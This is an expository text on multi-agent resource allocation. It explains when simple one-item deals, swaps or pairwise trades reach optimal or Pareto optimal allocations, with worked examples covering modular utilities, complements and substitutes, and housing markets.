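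Whether simple deals reach the optimum also depends on the starting allocation. Of the eight ways to divide the piano, the violin and the bow, only one is non-optimal and cannot be improved by any of the four simple types of deal. In that allocation, Ann has the piano and Bea has the violin and the bow. If Ann starts with all three items, she can reach the optimum by selling Bea the piano. If Bea starts with everything, one cluster deal is enough. However, simple deals can also lead to the allocation that they cannot improve. Suppose Ann has the piano and the violin and Bea has the bow. Neither can play the violin, and the total is 0. Ann could swap the piano for the bow, which would give both of them an instrument they can play. But she could also sell Bea the violin, which raises the total to 1 but leaves no simple deal that would raise it further.

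## Preferences for which one-item deals are enough

Simple deals can fail to reach an optimal allocation when an item's value to an agent depends on the agent's other items. If no item's value depends on other items in this way, agents that can pay each other never need to trade more than one item at a time.

### Additive utilities

Endriss and colleagues proved that when every agent values a bundle at the sum of its items' values (additive utility), any sequence of individually rational one-item deals ends at an allocation with the highest total welfare. They note that Sandholm had also observed this.

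Trading must end for the same reason as with unrestricted deals. The rest of the proof shows that the agents cannot get stuck early. With additive utilities, we can calculate total welfare item by item:

sw(A) = the sum, over all items r, of the value of r to the agent that holds it in A.

Suppose some allocation A′ has higher total welfare than A. Both totals are sums with one term per item, so at least one item must have a larger term in A′. The agent that holds this item in A′ therefore values it more than the agent that holds it in A. Moving only this item from its holder in A to its holder in A′ raises total welfare, so there is a price that suits both agents.

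The following values show how this works with three agents and three items.

| Item | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| b | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| c | 2 | 7 | 4 |

At the start, agent 1 holds b and c and agent 2 holds a, for a total value of 11. Suppose the agents take deals as they come across them and set each price halfway between the seller's value and the buyer's.

| Deal | Price | Total afterwards |
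|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 sells a to agent 1. | 5 | 13 |
| Agent 1 sells c to agent 3. | 3 | 15 |
| Agent 1 sells b to agent 2. | 6.50 | 18 |
| Agent 1 sells a to agent 3. | 7.50 | 21 |
| Agent 3 sells c to agent 2. | 5.50 | 24 |

Each item is now with the agent that values it most, so 24 is the highest possible total. Items a and c each passed through an agent that did not keep them, but the trades still reached this total because selling one item never changes what another is worth. By contrast, in the earlier example where one-item trading stopped at 11 instead of 17, agent 2's sale of r₂ cut its value for r₁ from 15 to 4.

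The result matters because one-item deals are the kind real systems can handle. In *Simple negotiation schemes for agents with simple preferences*, Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet (2009) cite the contract net as proof that protocols for such deals are workable, and consider anything much more complex very challenging to implement.

### A fixed value for holding nothing

Additive utility makes the empty bundle worth 0. Modular utility is slightly more general, because the empty bundle can have any value and each item adds a fixed amount to it:

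u(R) = u(∅) + the sum of [u({r}) − u(∅)] over all items r in R.

Suppose a haulage firm pays 100 a week for its depot, with or without deliveries, and each delivery adds a fixed cost. Its utility function is modular because the cost of each delivery doesn't depend on the others, but it is not additive because the firm's utility is −100 when it has no deliveries.

The convergence result still holds. Total welfare is now the sum of the agents' values for holding nothing, which no deal can change, plus one term per item, as before. The rest of the proof is the same.

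The firm's utility is modular only if it pays the fixed cost even in weeks with no deliveries. If it rents the depot only in weeks when it has deliveries, its first delivery costs 100 more than it would if the firm already had others, so the cost of a delivery depends on the rest of the bundle.

### Items that matter in groups

Sometimes items affect each other's value only within small groups. Suppose several delivery firms make a separate trip to each town. A firm's deliveries to the same town share a trip, so the cost of adding a delivery depends only on the firm's other deliveries to that town.

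*Negotiating over Small Bundles of Resources* (Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues, 2005) calls such utilities additively k-separable. The items fall into groups of at most k. An agent's utility is its value for holding nothing plus an amount for each group that depends only on the items it holds from that group. If all agents' utilities are k-separable with the same groups, any sequence of individually rational deals, each over at most k items, ends at the highest total welfare. So if no town has more than three deliveries, the firms never need a deal over more than three deliveries, however many towns there are.

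The proof uses groups in place of items. If A′ has a higher total than A, at least one group contributes more in A′. The agents can reassign that group's items as in A′ and leave the other items where they are, which moves at most k items and raises the total. Such a deal may involve more than two agents, for instance when two firms each pass a delivery for the same town to a third firm. When k = 1, the theorem reduces to the result for modular utilities, and when a single group contains all the items, it reduces to Sandholm's theorem for unrestricted deals.

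Small groups also make preferences easier to describe. For twenty items split into ten pairs, an agent needs to give only 31 numbers instead of more than a million.

Without the condition that all agents have the same groups, small deals may not be enough. Suppose agent 1 values items a and b at 4 together and at nothing apart, and c at 3. Agent 2 values b and c at 4 together and at nothing apart, and a at 1. If agent 2 starts with everything, the total value is 5, and it would be 7 if agent 1 had everything. But moving only one or two items to agent 1 lowers the total to 4 or less. Each agent's items fall into groups of at most two, but the groups overlap, so the only grouping that works for both agents puts all three items together.

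The groups must also be independent of each other. In the earlier example with Ann and Bea, grouping the violin with the bow and leaving the piano on its own fails this condition, because the piano is worth nothing extra to Bea once she has the violin and the bow. That is why they had to exchange one item for two. If Bea instead gained 1 for each instrument she could play, the groups would be independent and Ann could simply sell her the piano.

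### Substitutes

Both complements and substitutes can block one-item trading. Items are complements if they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and substitutes if they are worth less.

Suppose agent 1 needs one laptop for work. It values an old laptop, r₁, at 2 and a new one, r₂, at 3, but it values both together at only 3 because it would use only the new one. Agent 2 rents laptops out and values each at 1.50, so its utility is additive. Agent 1 has the old laptop and agent 2 has the new one.

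| Deal | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| no deal | 2 | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| Agent 2 passes r₂ to agent 1. | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Agent 1 passes r₁ to agent 2. | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The agents swap laptops. | 3 | 1.50 | 4.50 |

Agent 1 would pay less than 1 for the new laptop while it still has the old one, but agent 2 wants more than 1.50. Agent 1 can't sell the old laptop first either, because it would then have nothing to work on and would want more than 2, while agent 2 would pay less than 1.50. With one-item deals, agent 1 must at some point have two laptops or none, and either leaves it worse off than at the start. A swap avoids this, and if agent 1 pays 0.50 on top, both agents are better off.

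### No larger class keeps the guarantee

Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet (2005) proved in *On Maximal Classes of Utility Functions for Efficient One-to-One Negotiation* that the modular class is maximal, meaning that no other utility function can be added to it without losing the guarantee. For any utility function that is not modular, there are modular utilities for the other agents, and a starting allocation, from which individually rational one-item deals cannot reach the optimum. This can happen with only two agents.

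For the proof, suppose agent 1's utility is not modular. Then there are two items, r₁ and r₂, that affect each other's value when agent 1 holds some bundle X of other items. Let b be the utility agent 1 gains from adding r₁ alone to X, c the gain from adding r₂ alone, and b + c + d the gain from adding both. Here d measures the interaction between the two items. It is positive for complements and negative for substitutes, and it cannot be 0.

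Suppose agent 1 holds the bundle X and agent 2 holds all the other items except r₁ and r₂. Suppose also that agent 2 values its own items so highly, and dislikes those in X so strongly, that none of them will ever move. Then only r₁ and r₂ can be traded, and we can choose agent 2's values for them to create a trap. The table leaves out the constant value of the other items.

| | Complements (d > 0) | Substitutes (d < 0) |
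|---|---|---|
| Agent 2's value for r₁ | b + d/4 | b + d/4 |
| Agent 2's value for r₂ | c + d/4 | c + 3d/4 |
| Starting allocation | Agent 2 has both. | Agent 1 has r₁ and agent 2 has r₂. |
| Total at the start | b + c + d/2 | b + c + 3d/4 |
| Total after either one-item deal | b + c + d/4 | b + c + d |
| Highest total | b + c + d | b + c + d/4 |

In both columns, either one-item deal lowers the total, although a better allocation exists. The laptop example has b = 2, c = 3 and d = −2.

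With complements, one agent with complementary preferences is enough to prevent one-item deals from reaching the optimal allocation, although both agents had such preferences in the original example. Agent 1 from the example with totals of 7 and 8 values the items at 2 and 3 separately and 7 together, so d = 2. Agent 2 now values them at 2.50 and 3.50 separately and 6 together. If agent 2 starts with both items, the total is 6. It would be 7 if agent 1 had both, but selling either item alone lowers it to 5.50.

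This theorem is harder to dismiss as artificial than the necessity theorem, which tailors every agent's utility to a particular deal. Here agent 1 can have any non-modular utility function, and the second agent, chosen so that one-item deals stop short of an optimal allocation, has modular preferences. In these examples, though, stopping early loses only half the size of the interaction, so a slight interaction leads to a slight loss.

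### Allowing all bilateral deals

Cluster deals and swaps would free the agents from both traps. When there are only two agents, every deal is bilateral, so agents that can make any bilateral deal always reach the optimum. But Chevaleyre and colleagues showed in 2009 that with three or more agents, the modular class is still maximal even if every bilateral deal is allowed. They call this result "both sobering and surprising", given how much more these deals allow than one-item deals.

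With complements, simple deals can fail to reach an optimal allocation when one agent wants to buy a pair of items from two different owners. Suppose a developer values two neighbouring plots of land at 2 and 3 separately but at 8 together. Two owners have one plot each, and both value the first plot at 3 and the second at 4. The total value is 7, and it would be 8 if the developer had both plots. Selling either plot alone to the developer lowers the total to 6, and trades between the owners leave it at 7 because their values are the same. The developer has to buy both plots at once, which takes a deal among three agents.

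When items are substitutes, agents can get stuck in something like a housing chain. Suppose either of two flats is worth 6 to Ann, but a second would add nothing. She owns flat 2. Flat 1 belongs to Bob and is worth 2 to him and nothing to Carla. Carla has no flat, and flat 2 is worth 3 to her and nothing to Bob. The total value is 8, and it would be 9 if Ann bought flat 1 and sold flat 2 to Carla. If Ann buys first, the total falls to 6, and if she sells first, it falls to 5. Every other deal between two of them also lowers the total.

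The published proof for substitutes has a small gap. In the proof, the agent in Bob's position values the other item at 0. That agent could swap with the one in Ann's position, which sometimes raises the total, and the proof does not account for this. The theorem still holds, because we can make Bob's value for flat 2 so negative that he would never take it.

The result does not extend to deals among up to three agents, because with two items such deals are always enough, whatever the agents' preferences. A deal over two items can involve at most four agents, and a deal among four is two separate sales.

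### Why substitutes are easier with prices

Economists often treat substitutes as the easy case. Paes Leme, in *Gross Substitutability*, explains that a natural price-adjustment process settles at an equilibrium, where supply matches demand, exactly when items are substitutes in a standard sense. Nobody has to hold an unwanted combination of items while prices adjust, so this result is consistent with the laptop example.

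The same is true when agents bargain in pairs before carrying out any trades. *Decentralized Convergence to Equilibrium Prices in Trading Networks* (Lock, Evans and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which each agent keeps a standing offer for every possible trade and revises its offers in turn. Trades go ahead only when nobody wants to change an offer. With substitutes, offers provably settle in certain sparse networks, and they also settled in simulations of other networks. In one example without substitutes, a seller with complementary preferences and a buyer cycle through offers forever.

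*Quality of local equilibria in discrete exchange economies* (2018) helps identify what one-item deals lack. Suppose every item has a posted price and all agents have substitutes preferences. If no agent wants to add an item, drop one, or exchange one of its items for another at these prices, then every agent has its best bundle. At prices of 1.75 for the old laptop and 1.25 for the new one, neither agent wants to only buy or only sell a laptop, but agent 1 wants to exchange one for the other.

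One-item and swap deals together are still not enough for substitutes, because a swap needs a partner who wants the other side of it, while an exchange at posted prices is with the whole market. An example adapted from Chevaleyre and colleagues shows the difference. Three agents can each use only one item, and each values one item at 5, another at 4 and the third at nothing.

| Item | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
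|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| r₂ | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| r₃ | 0 | 4 | 5 |

If each agent starts with the item it values at 4, the total value is 12. Any deal between two agents lowers it to 9 or less, and only a rotation among all three raises it to 15.

### Why maximal does not mean necessary

One-item deals can be enough even when some agent's utility is not modular, and this is consistent with the maximality theorem. Suppose two agents each value either of two items at 10 but both together at 0, perhaps because they have no room for a second. If one agent has both items, passing one to the other raises the total from 0 to 20, which is the optimum. One-item deals always work here, although neither agent's utility is modular.

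One-item deals are also always enough for some classes of non-modular utilities. In one such class, an agent is equally happy with any bundle that contains at least one item. Chevaleyre and colleagues mention this class but consider it too limited to be of much interest. By the maximality theorem, one-item deals are no longer always enough if this class is combined with the modular class.

No condition on individual utilities is both necessary and sufficient for one-item deals to work. An example uses two utility functions for the items r₁ and r₂.

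| Bundle | Function f | Function g |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| r₁ | 1 | 5 |
| r₂ | 2 | 5 |
| r₁ and r₂ | 3 | 5 |

One-item deals always reach the optimum if both agents have f, which is additive, or if both have g. An exact condition on each agent's preferences separately would therefore have to accept both functions. But if agent 1 has f and holds r₁, while agent 2 has g and holds r₂, the total is 6. A swap would raise it to 7, but one-item deals would lower it to 3 or 5. Whether one-item deals work depends on the combination of the agents' preferences, and for many ways of describing preferences, checking a combination is computationally intractable.

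Modularity is still useful because a designer can check it one agent at a time. An agent with modular utility can join or leave without anyone rechecking the others.

### How plausible is additivity?

Additive utility is a common assumption partly because it is convenient. *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (2020) describes it as a balance between expressiveness and ease of elicitation, since each agent reports only one value per item. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) also builds additivity into its experiments on trade between language-model agents by giving each agent a fixed value per unit of each resource, so a sixth unit is worth as much as the first. Because experiments like this assume additivity, they cannot show whether real preferences are additive.

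Some evidence comes from students choosing courses. In *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, Budish and Kessler (2022) tested a new course allocation system, which the Wharton School later adopted. Students gave each course a value and could adjust for combinations. According to figures in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (2022), they made only 1.08 adjustments on average, and the median was 0, so at least half reported purely additive values.

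These reports may make preferences look simpler than they are. Budish and Kessler found that reporting mistakes harmed the system's performance. When students compared two schedules directly, their choices matched their reported values only 84% of the time. Some students may have cared about combinations but not bothered to report them.

Additivity is most plausible for unrelated items, such as collectables that a dealer plans to resell one by one. It is much less plausible when an agent needs several items for one purpose, or needs only one of several. *To Give or Not to Give* (2016) notes that many real allocation problems involve complements to some degree. Substitutes are common too. In an example from Lock and colleagues, a coffee roaster wants raw beans from either of two farms but not both.

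For tasks, additivity requires that doing one job never changes the cost of another. Costs were not additive for Sandholm's delivery firms when two deliveries shared a trip, because this made the deliveries complements. Limited capacity can instead make a second job more expensive, as with the couriers whose vans held only one load. Real transport firms have both shared trips and full vans, so one-item deals are not guaranteed to reach an optimal allocation in the problem that inspired the theory. Additivity is more realistic for independent jobs, provided that each agent has plenty of spare capacity.

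When complements form clear groups, a designer can allow deals over whole groups, but real preferences may not meet the conditions this requires. *Fair Allocation with Dichotomous Preferences over Item Complements* (2026) models agents who value items only in groups of at most k. Each agent can have its own groups, and one group can substitute for another. Ann and Bea's preferences for the piano, violin and bow fit this model with groups of at most two, but they needed a deal over three items.

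## Deals without payments and Pareto optimality

Without payments, nobody can compensate an agent that would lose from a deal, so that agent refuses, however much the others would gain. In an earlier example, the only resource is worth 4 to its holder and 7 to another agent. Without payments, the holder keeps it. Trading without payments therefore can't guarantee the highest total welfare, even with additive utilities and a single resource.

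The loss can be large. In the earlier example with three agents and two resources, the highest possible total is 17. Seven of the nine allocations are Pareto optimal, so agents that start at one of them cannot trade without making someone worse off. From each of the other two, the only deal that hurts nobody is a swap with agent 3, which brings the total to 10 or 11. The agents end at 17 only if agent 2 starts with both resources.

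Endriss and colleagues therefore ask whether trading without payments can at least guarantee a Pareto optimal allocation.

### Cooperative rationality

Formally, a deal (A, A′) is cooperatively rational if

uᵢ(A′) ≥ uᵢ(A) for every agent i, and uⱼ(A′) > uⱼ(A) for at least one agent j.

The second condition prevents endless trading. Without it, two agents could keep passing back and forth an item that neither wants. The agent that gains could, for instance, be the one that proposes the deal.

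Requiring every deal to benefit everyone involved would be too strict. Suppose Ann has a bicycle pump that is worth nothing to her and 5 to Bob. If she accepted only deals that benefited her, she would keep the pump. Trading would then stop at an allocation that is not Pareto optimal, because giving Bob the pump would help him without making Ann worse off. Payments avoid this problem because Bob can offer Ann a cent for the pump.

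Cooperatively rational agents are still self-interested in that they never accept a loss to help someone else. Like Pareto optimality, cooperative rationality depends only on how each agent ranks its own bundles. If we multiplied all of Ann's utilities by 100, she would accept the same deals.

### Why trading ends in a Pareto optimal allocation

Endriss and colleagues prove that any sequence of cooperatively rational deals eventually ends in a Pareto optimal allocation if deals can involve any number of agents and items.

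Each deal makes at least one agent better off and none worse off, so it raises total welfare, and trading must end for the same reason as with payments. The final allocation must be Pareto optimal. If an allocation A is not Pareto optimal, some other allocation A′ is better for at least one agent and worse for none, so moving from A to A′ is itself a cooperatively rational deal and trading cannot have ended at A.

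If agents accepted only deals that benefited everyone involved, the last step would fail, because some agents involved in the move from A to A′ might gain nothing.

The theorem doesn't determine which Pareto optimal allocation the agents reach, and this can depend on early deals. Suppose Ann's pump is worth 2 to Bob and 9 to Carla. If Ann gives it to Bob, Carla can get it only if she has something he wants in return. Bob having the pump and Carla having it are both Pareto optimal outcomes, but the total value is 2 in the first and 9 in the second. With payments, the order of deals wouldn't affect the total, since Carla could buy the pump from Bob for anything between 2 and 9.

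### Complicated deals are still necessary

As with payments, restricting the size of deals can prevent agents from reaching an optimal allocation. For every deal that does not split into deals among separate groups, there are utilities and a starting allocation for which agents making only cooperatively rational deals need that deal to reach a Pareto optimal allocation.

Endriss and colleagues reuse their earlier construction, in which utilities are 0 or 1 and only the chosen deal raises total utility. That deal helps agent j and hurts nobody, so it is cooperatively rational. No other deal from the same allocation is cooperatively rational, because none raises total utility.

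They state that the result also holds for monotonic utilities, under which extra items never make an agent worse off, but it fails for some deals. Suppose a single deal passes a desk from Ann to Bob and a lamp from Ann to Carla. This deal cannot be split into deals between separate groups of agents, because Ann takes part in both transfers. If Ann's utility is monotonic and she is willing to give up both items for nothing, she must also be willing to give up either one alone. She can therefore start by giving Bob the desk or Carla the lamp, whichever gift benefits its recipient, so the agents never need the combined deal.

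The proof for monotonic utilities does work for deals in which each agent receives as many items as it gives up. These deals include the rings described earlier, so a limit on the number of agents in a deal can still prevent a Pareto optimal outcome.

Endriss and colleagues mention another exception. If every agent values holding nothing at 0 and every other bundle above 0, no agent will give away everything it has and get nothing back. Deals that require this are never acceptable, so they are never necessary.

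### Items that agents either need or do not need

One-item deals without payments reach the highest total welfare when utilities are additive and each item is worth 0 or 1 to each agent. Endriss and colleagues call these 0-1 utilities.

The total is highest when every item that somebody wants is with an agent that wants it. In any other allocation, some agent has an item that is worth 0 to it and 1 to another agent. Giving the item to that other agent raises the total by 1 and leaves the giver no worse off, so the deal is cooperatively rational. Trading can therefore stop only when the total is at its highest.

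Payments are unnecessary here because moving an item to an agent that values it more never hurts the agent that gives it up. The same argument works if some items are worth more than others, as long as everyone who wants an item values it equally. For example, a drill could be worth 10 to every agent that needs one, and a hammer could be worth 3. In the example with values of 4 and 7, both agents want the resource but value it differently, so the holder would need compensation for giving it up.

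These utilities suit agents that need certain items, each for a separate job. If an agent needs a drill and a drill bit for the same job, its preferences may be dichotomous but are not additive, and complicated deals can then be necessary.

### A cycle in which no pair can trade

With more varied preferences, deals between two agents may not be enough even if utilities are additive. In the following example, each trader has one good, values it at 1 and values the next trader's good at 2.

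| Trader | Holds | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | b | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | c | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Trader 1 has a and wants b, trader 2 has b and wants c, and trader 3 has c and wants a. None of them has any use for the remaining item, so no two of them can make a trade that helps one without hurting the other. If all three trade at once, each gets the item they want, and everyone's utility doubles from 1 to 2.

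The same problem arises with divisible goods. If each trader had a litre of something, no pair could agree to exchange even a few drops. It can also arise when the unwanted goods have some value. If trader 2 valued a at 0.4 per litre, it would want at least 2.5 litres of a for each litre of b, while trader 1 would give at most 2. The traders remain stuck as long as each values the unwanted good at most half as much as its own.

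Economists have long studied when trade in pairs is enough to reach a Pareto optimal allocation of divisible goods. Goldman and Starr (1982), in *Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities*, call an allocation pairwise optimal if no two traders can redistribute their goods between themselves so that one gains and the other does not lose. An allocation is t-wise optimal if no group of at most t traders can redistribute their goods so that at least one gains and none loses. Every Pareto optimal allocation is pairwise optimal, but the cycle shows that a pairwise optimal allocation may not be Pareto optimal.

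In their own example, no two traders can make a deal that benefits both, although every pair has a good in common. Trader 1 has one unit each of goods 1 and 2, trader 2 has one unit each of goods 2 and 3, and trader 3 has one unit each of goods 3 and 1. Each values the first good listed at 2 per unit, the second at 1 and the missing one at 0. Trader 1, for example, wants more of good 1, but the only other holder is trader 3, who has no use for good 2. If each trader instead passes 0.1 units of its second-favourite good to the trader who values it most, each gives up 0.1 in value and gains 0.2.

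A pairwise optimal allocation may not be Pareto optimal when traders hold none of some goods. Ghosal and Porter (2010), in *Decentralized Exchange, Out-of-Equilibrium Dynamics and Convergence to Efficiency*, show that it is Pareto optimal if utilities are smooth and everyone has some of every good. Any two traders must then be willing to exchange small amounts of any two goods at the same rate, because otherwise they could both gain by trading. The whole group therefore shares the same rates, and no larger exchange can help. But Goldman and Starr point out that most people consume none of most goods, especially if we count goods of different quality or at different places as distinct.

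### A good that everyone holds

A theorem that Feldman published in 1973 requires only that all traders hold one good in common. As Goldman and Starr state it, pairwise optimality implies Pareto optimality if every trader has a positive amount of that good, whatever else they hold.

The framework assumes that utilities are smooth and quasi-concave. Quasi-concavity means that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the less preferred of the two. Every trader must hold something and want more of at least one good, and every good must have a holder and someone who wants more of it. The framework also covers only economies in which, at any Pareto optimal allocation, there are prices at which nobody wants to trade.

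Suppose each trader in the cycle also has 2 units of a fourth good, m, which everyone values at 1 per unit. The table shows how they can now reach the result of the three-way exchange by trading in pairs.

| Trade | Trader 1's utility | Trader 2's utility | Trader 3's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| before trading | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trader 1 buys b from trader 2 for 1.50 of m. | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3 |
| Trader 2 buys c from trader 3 for 1.50 of m. | 3.50 | 4 | 3.50 |
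| Trader 3 buys a from trader 1 for 1.50 of m. | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each trader ends up with the good it wanted and the 2 units of m it started with. Trader 2 has no use for trader 1's own good, but it accepts m for b because m is valuable in itself. Here m plays the role of side payments in the model with money, where one-item deals would also be enough because the utilities are additive.

If a, b and c are divisible, the traders need very little of m. With 0.15 units each, they could trade a tenth of each good at the same prices, and everyone would end the round with 0.15 units again. Ten such rounds would complete the exchange. If the goods are indivisible, trader 1 needs more than 1 unit of m to make the first purchase, because trader 2 will not sell b for less.

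To see why the theorem holds, suppose everyone has some m and no pair of traders can improve on the allocation. Then everyone must want m, because a trader that didn't could give some to one that did. We can therefore measure how much each trader values a little more of any good by how much m it would give up to get it. The traders that hold a good must be those that value it most, since anyone who valued it more could trade some m for a little of it.

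Let the price of each good be the highest value that any trader places on it. In any redistribution, a trader that gives up a small amount of a good loses exactly the price of that amount, and a trader that receives the same amount gains at most that price. The amounts given up equal the amounts received, so the total gain, measured in m, cannot be positive, and nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. If utilities are concave, so that further units of a good add less and less, the same limit holds for larger changes.

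The condition must hold at the allocation where pairs stop trading. The existence of a suitable good isn't enough. If a fourth trader held all of m and wanted none of the other goods, traders 1, 2 and 3 would still be stuck. A trader that begins with some m may also trade it all away, and the theorem then no longer guarantees a Pareto optimal result.

A good that everyone holds and accepts can also make trade simpler to organise. Ostroy and Starr (1974) argue in *Money and the Decentralization of Exchange* that such a good saves traders from having to tell each other who wants what. In the example, trader 2 can sell b without knowing that trader 1 will later sell a to trader 3.

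### A trader that holds every good

Rader had found a different condition in 1968. In the same framework, pairwise optimality implies Pareto optimality if one trader has a positive amount of every good, even if each of the others has only one good.

Such a trader can act like a shopkeeper. Suppose a fourth trader joins the original cycle with one unit each of a, b and c, and values each good at 1 per unit. Trader 1 gives the shopkeeper its unit of a for 0.8 units of b, trader 2 gives its unit of b for 0.8 units of c, and trader 3 gives its unit of c for 0.8 units of a. The three traders' utilities rise from 1 to 1.6, and the shopkeeper's rises from 3 to 3.6. All four are better off, although each trade involves only two of them.

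The shopkeeper's own valuations determine the prices. If no trader can profitably deal with the shopkeeper, then every agent is content with its holdings at those prices, and a larger group could not do better.

Goldman and Starr found that these two theorems are closely related. If we treat goods as traders and traders as goods, the condition that one trader has every good becomes the condition that every trader has one particular good. They proved that, for any allocation, t-wise optimality guarantees Pareto optimality if and only if it also does so after this swap.

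They also extended both theorems to exchanges among up to t traders. Such exchanges are enough at any allocation where some trader lacks at most t − 2 goods, or where at most t − 2 traders lack some particular good. With t = 2, these are the conditions of Rader and Feldman. With t = 3, the exchanges are still enough if the shopkeeper lacks one good or if one trader lacks m.

The number of goods also limits how many traders an exchange needs. Goldman and Starr use earlier results to show that with N goods, exchanges among up to N traders are always enough in their framework. Any beneficial redistribution breaks down into cycles in which each trader gives one good and receives another, and no good appears twice. With two goods, exchanges between pairs are therefore enough, however many traders there are. The three-trader cycle has three goods, the smallest number for which pairs can fail.

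Goldman and Starr gave a sufficient condition and a necessary condition for exchanges among t traders to be enough, but they did not find a condition that is both. Some allocations satisfy only the necessary one.

### Whether trade in pairs gets that far

These theorems describe allocations at which no pair of agents can gain by trading with each other. With divisible goods, agents might never reach such an allocation, because they could make infinitely many trades, each smaller than the last.

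*Reaching an Equilibrium of Prices and Holdings of Goods* (Deride, Jofré and Rockafellar, 2023) describes Feldman's trading process, in which two traders exchange bundles until neither can gain without hurting the other, and then another pair takes over. Feldman showed that if one good is enough like money, any allocation the process keeps returning arbitrarily close to is Pareto optimal. This result does not establish whether the process settles at a single allocation.

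Ghosal and Porter's traders know less and bargain less thoroughly. Pairs meet at random, and one trader proposes a random exchange that it would gain from. The other accepts if it would gain too. With probability one, the allocations approach a set of pairwise optimal ones, provided that traders don't become ever less likely to propose useful exchanges. In simulations with 25 to 100 agents, total utility approached its final level roughly exponentially, and the number of agents made little difference. Progress was slower when everyone had to trade through one central agent.

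Ghosal and Porter also give an example, adapted from Scarf, in which their traders never start trading. Agent 1's utility is the smaller of its amounts of goods 1 and 2, agent 2's is the smaller of goods 2 and 3, and agent 3's is the smaller of goods 3 and 1. Each starts with one unit of the good that shares its number, so everyone has a utility of 0, and no exchange between two agents helps both. Trade begins if agents occasionally accept small losses. In Ghosal and Porter's simulation, accepting losses more often raised utility faster at first but left it somewhat lower in the long run.

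Cooperative rationality would solve this problem without any agent losing utility. Agent 2 has no use for good 2 on its own, so it can give half a unit to agent 1. Agent 3 can then give half a unit of good 3 to agent 2, and agent 1 can give half a unit of good 1 to agent 3. Everyone ends up with a utility of 0.5. The agents got stuck only because each required a gain from every trade.

Traders may also fail to make deals that would benefit both sides. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (Riane, 2025) models traders who set their own prices and propose quantities at the same time. Each pair exchanges the smaller of the two quantities proposed, so a trader gains nothing by proposing a trade if nobody else does. No trade at all is therefore always an equilibrium.

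Deride and colleagues obtain a stronger convergence result for traders who buy and sell a single good at a time for money. The traders' utilities are smooth and concave, and every trader always keeps some money. If trading continues to involve every trader and every good, holdings and prices settle at a particular equilibrium, which is Pareto optimal. The equilibrium depends on who trades with whom, so the same starting point can lead to different outcomes.

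This result covers some utilities for which goods are complements, although complements can block one-item deals when items are indivisible. Divisible goods differ because agents can trade them in small amounts. If an agent with smooth utility sells a tiny amount of one good, the values of its other goods hardly change, so its utility is almost additive over small trades. Selling an indivisible item can change the value of everything that goes with it, and the agent cannot avoid this by selling only a small part of the item.

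## Swaps when each agent holds one object

Suppose each of n agents holds one object, can use only one, and has no money. Economists call this a housing market, after a model that Shapley and Scarf published in 1974. Each agent ranks all n objects from best to worst, without ties. Two agents swap only if each prefers the other's object to its own.

Swapping always ends. Each swap moves two agents up their rankings by at least one place, and no agent can rise more than n − 1 places, so n agents can make at most n(n − 1)/2 swaps, or 45 for ten agents.

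The agents may still stop before reaching an optimal allocation. In the earlier cycle of three traders, a three-way exchange would give everyone their favourite object, but no two traders want to swap. Brandt and Wilczynski (2024), in *On the Convergence of Swap Dynamics to Pareto-Optimal Matchings*, extend this example to any number of agents. The agents form a ring, and each ranks the next agent's object first and its own second. Only an exchange among all n agents can then help anyone.

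Any reallocation in a housing market consists of separate cycles in which each agent passes its object to the next. An allocation is therefore Pareto optimal exactly when no cycle would benefit all its members. A swap is the shortest cycle, with only two agents, so the question is when swaps alone can reach a Pareto optimal allocation.

### Top trading cycles

Shapley and Scarf described a centralised procedure, which they credited to David Gale, that always finds a Pareto optimal allocation. Each agent points to the agent that holds its favourite object, possibly itself. If we follow the pointers from any agent, we eventually return to an agent we have already passed, so there is always at least one cycle. The agents in a cycle take their favourite objects and leave. The remaining agents repeat the process with the remaining objects until nobody is left.

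In an example adapted from *Swap dynamics in single-peaked housing markets* (Beynier, Maudet and colleagues, 2021), five tenants live on different floors of a building.

| Tenant | Floor at the start | Floors from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3, 4, 5, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3, 4, 5, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4, 5, 3, 2, 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 2, 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Tenants 3 and 4 point to each other, so they swap and leave. Of the remaining floors, tenants 1 and 2 both want floor 5, and tenant 5 wants floor 1. Tenants 1 and 5 therefore swap, and tenant 2 stays on floor 2.

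The result is Pareto optimal because the first agents to leave have their favourite objects, and later ones have the best of what the earlier ones left. The procedure also leaves nobody worse off than at the start and is strategy-proof, meaning no agent can gain by misreporting its preferences. Ma proved in 1994 that no other rule has all three properties for strict preferences, as *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses* (2026) recounts. The result is also the only allocation in the core, meaning the only one where no group of agents could have done better by trading their original objects among themselves.

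The main drawback is that the procedure needs a coordinator and may produce long cycles, which fail if a single member drops out. Kidney exchange programmes usually limit cycles to two or three members for practical reasons like this. In simulations with up to 60 agents, Beynier and colleagues found that one top trading cycle could include 35% of the agents.

### Single-peaked preferences

Swaps are enough to reach an optimal allocation if preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the objects have a common order, such as floors from bottom to top, and each agent likes objects less the further they are from its favourite in either direction. Agents can have different favourites, and their preferences can fall faster in one direction than in the other. Tenant 3, for example, likes floor 4 best and prefers floor 5 to floor 3. All five tenants have single-peaked preferences.

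*The Power of Swap Deals in Distributed Resource Allocation* (Damamme, Beynier and colleagues, 2015) proves that if preferences are single-peaked, every sequence of swaps ends in a Pareto optimal allocation. Beynier and colleagues restate the result to say that, with such preferences, an allocation is Pareto optimal if and only if no two agents want to swap.

The proof relies on the fact that no agent ranks the middle of any three objects last. An agent whose favourite lies to the left of the middle object prefers the middle object to the one on the right, and the same holds with left and right reversed.

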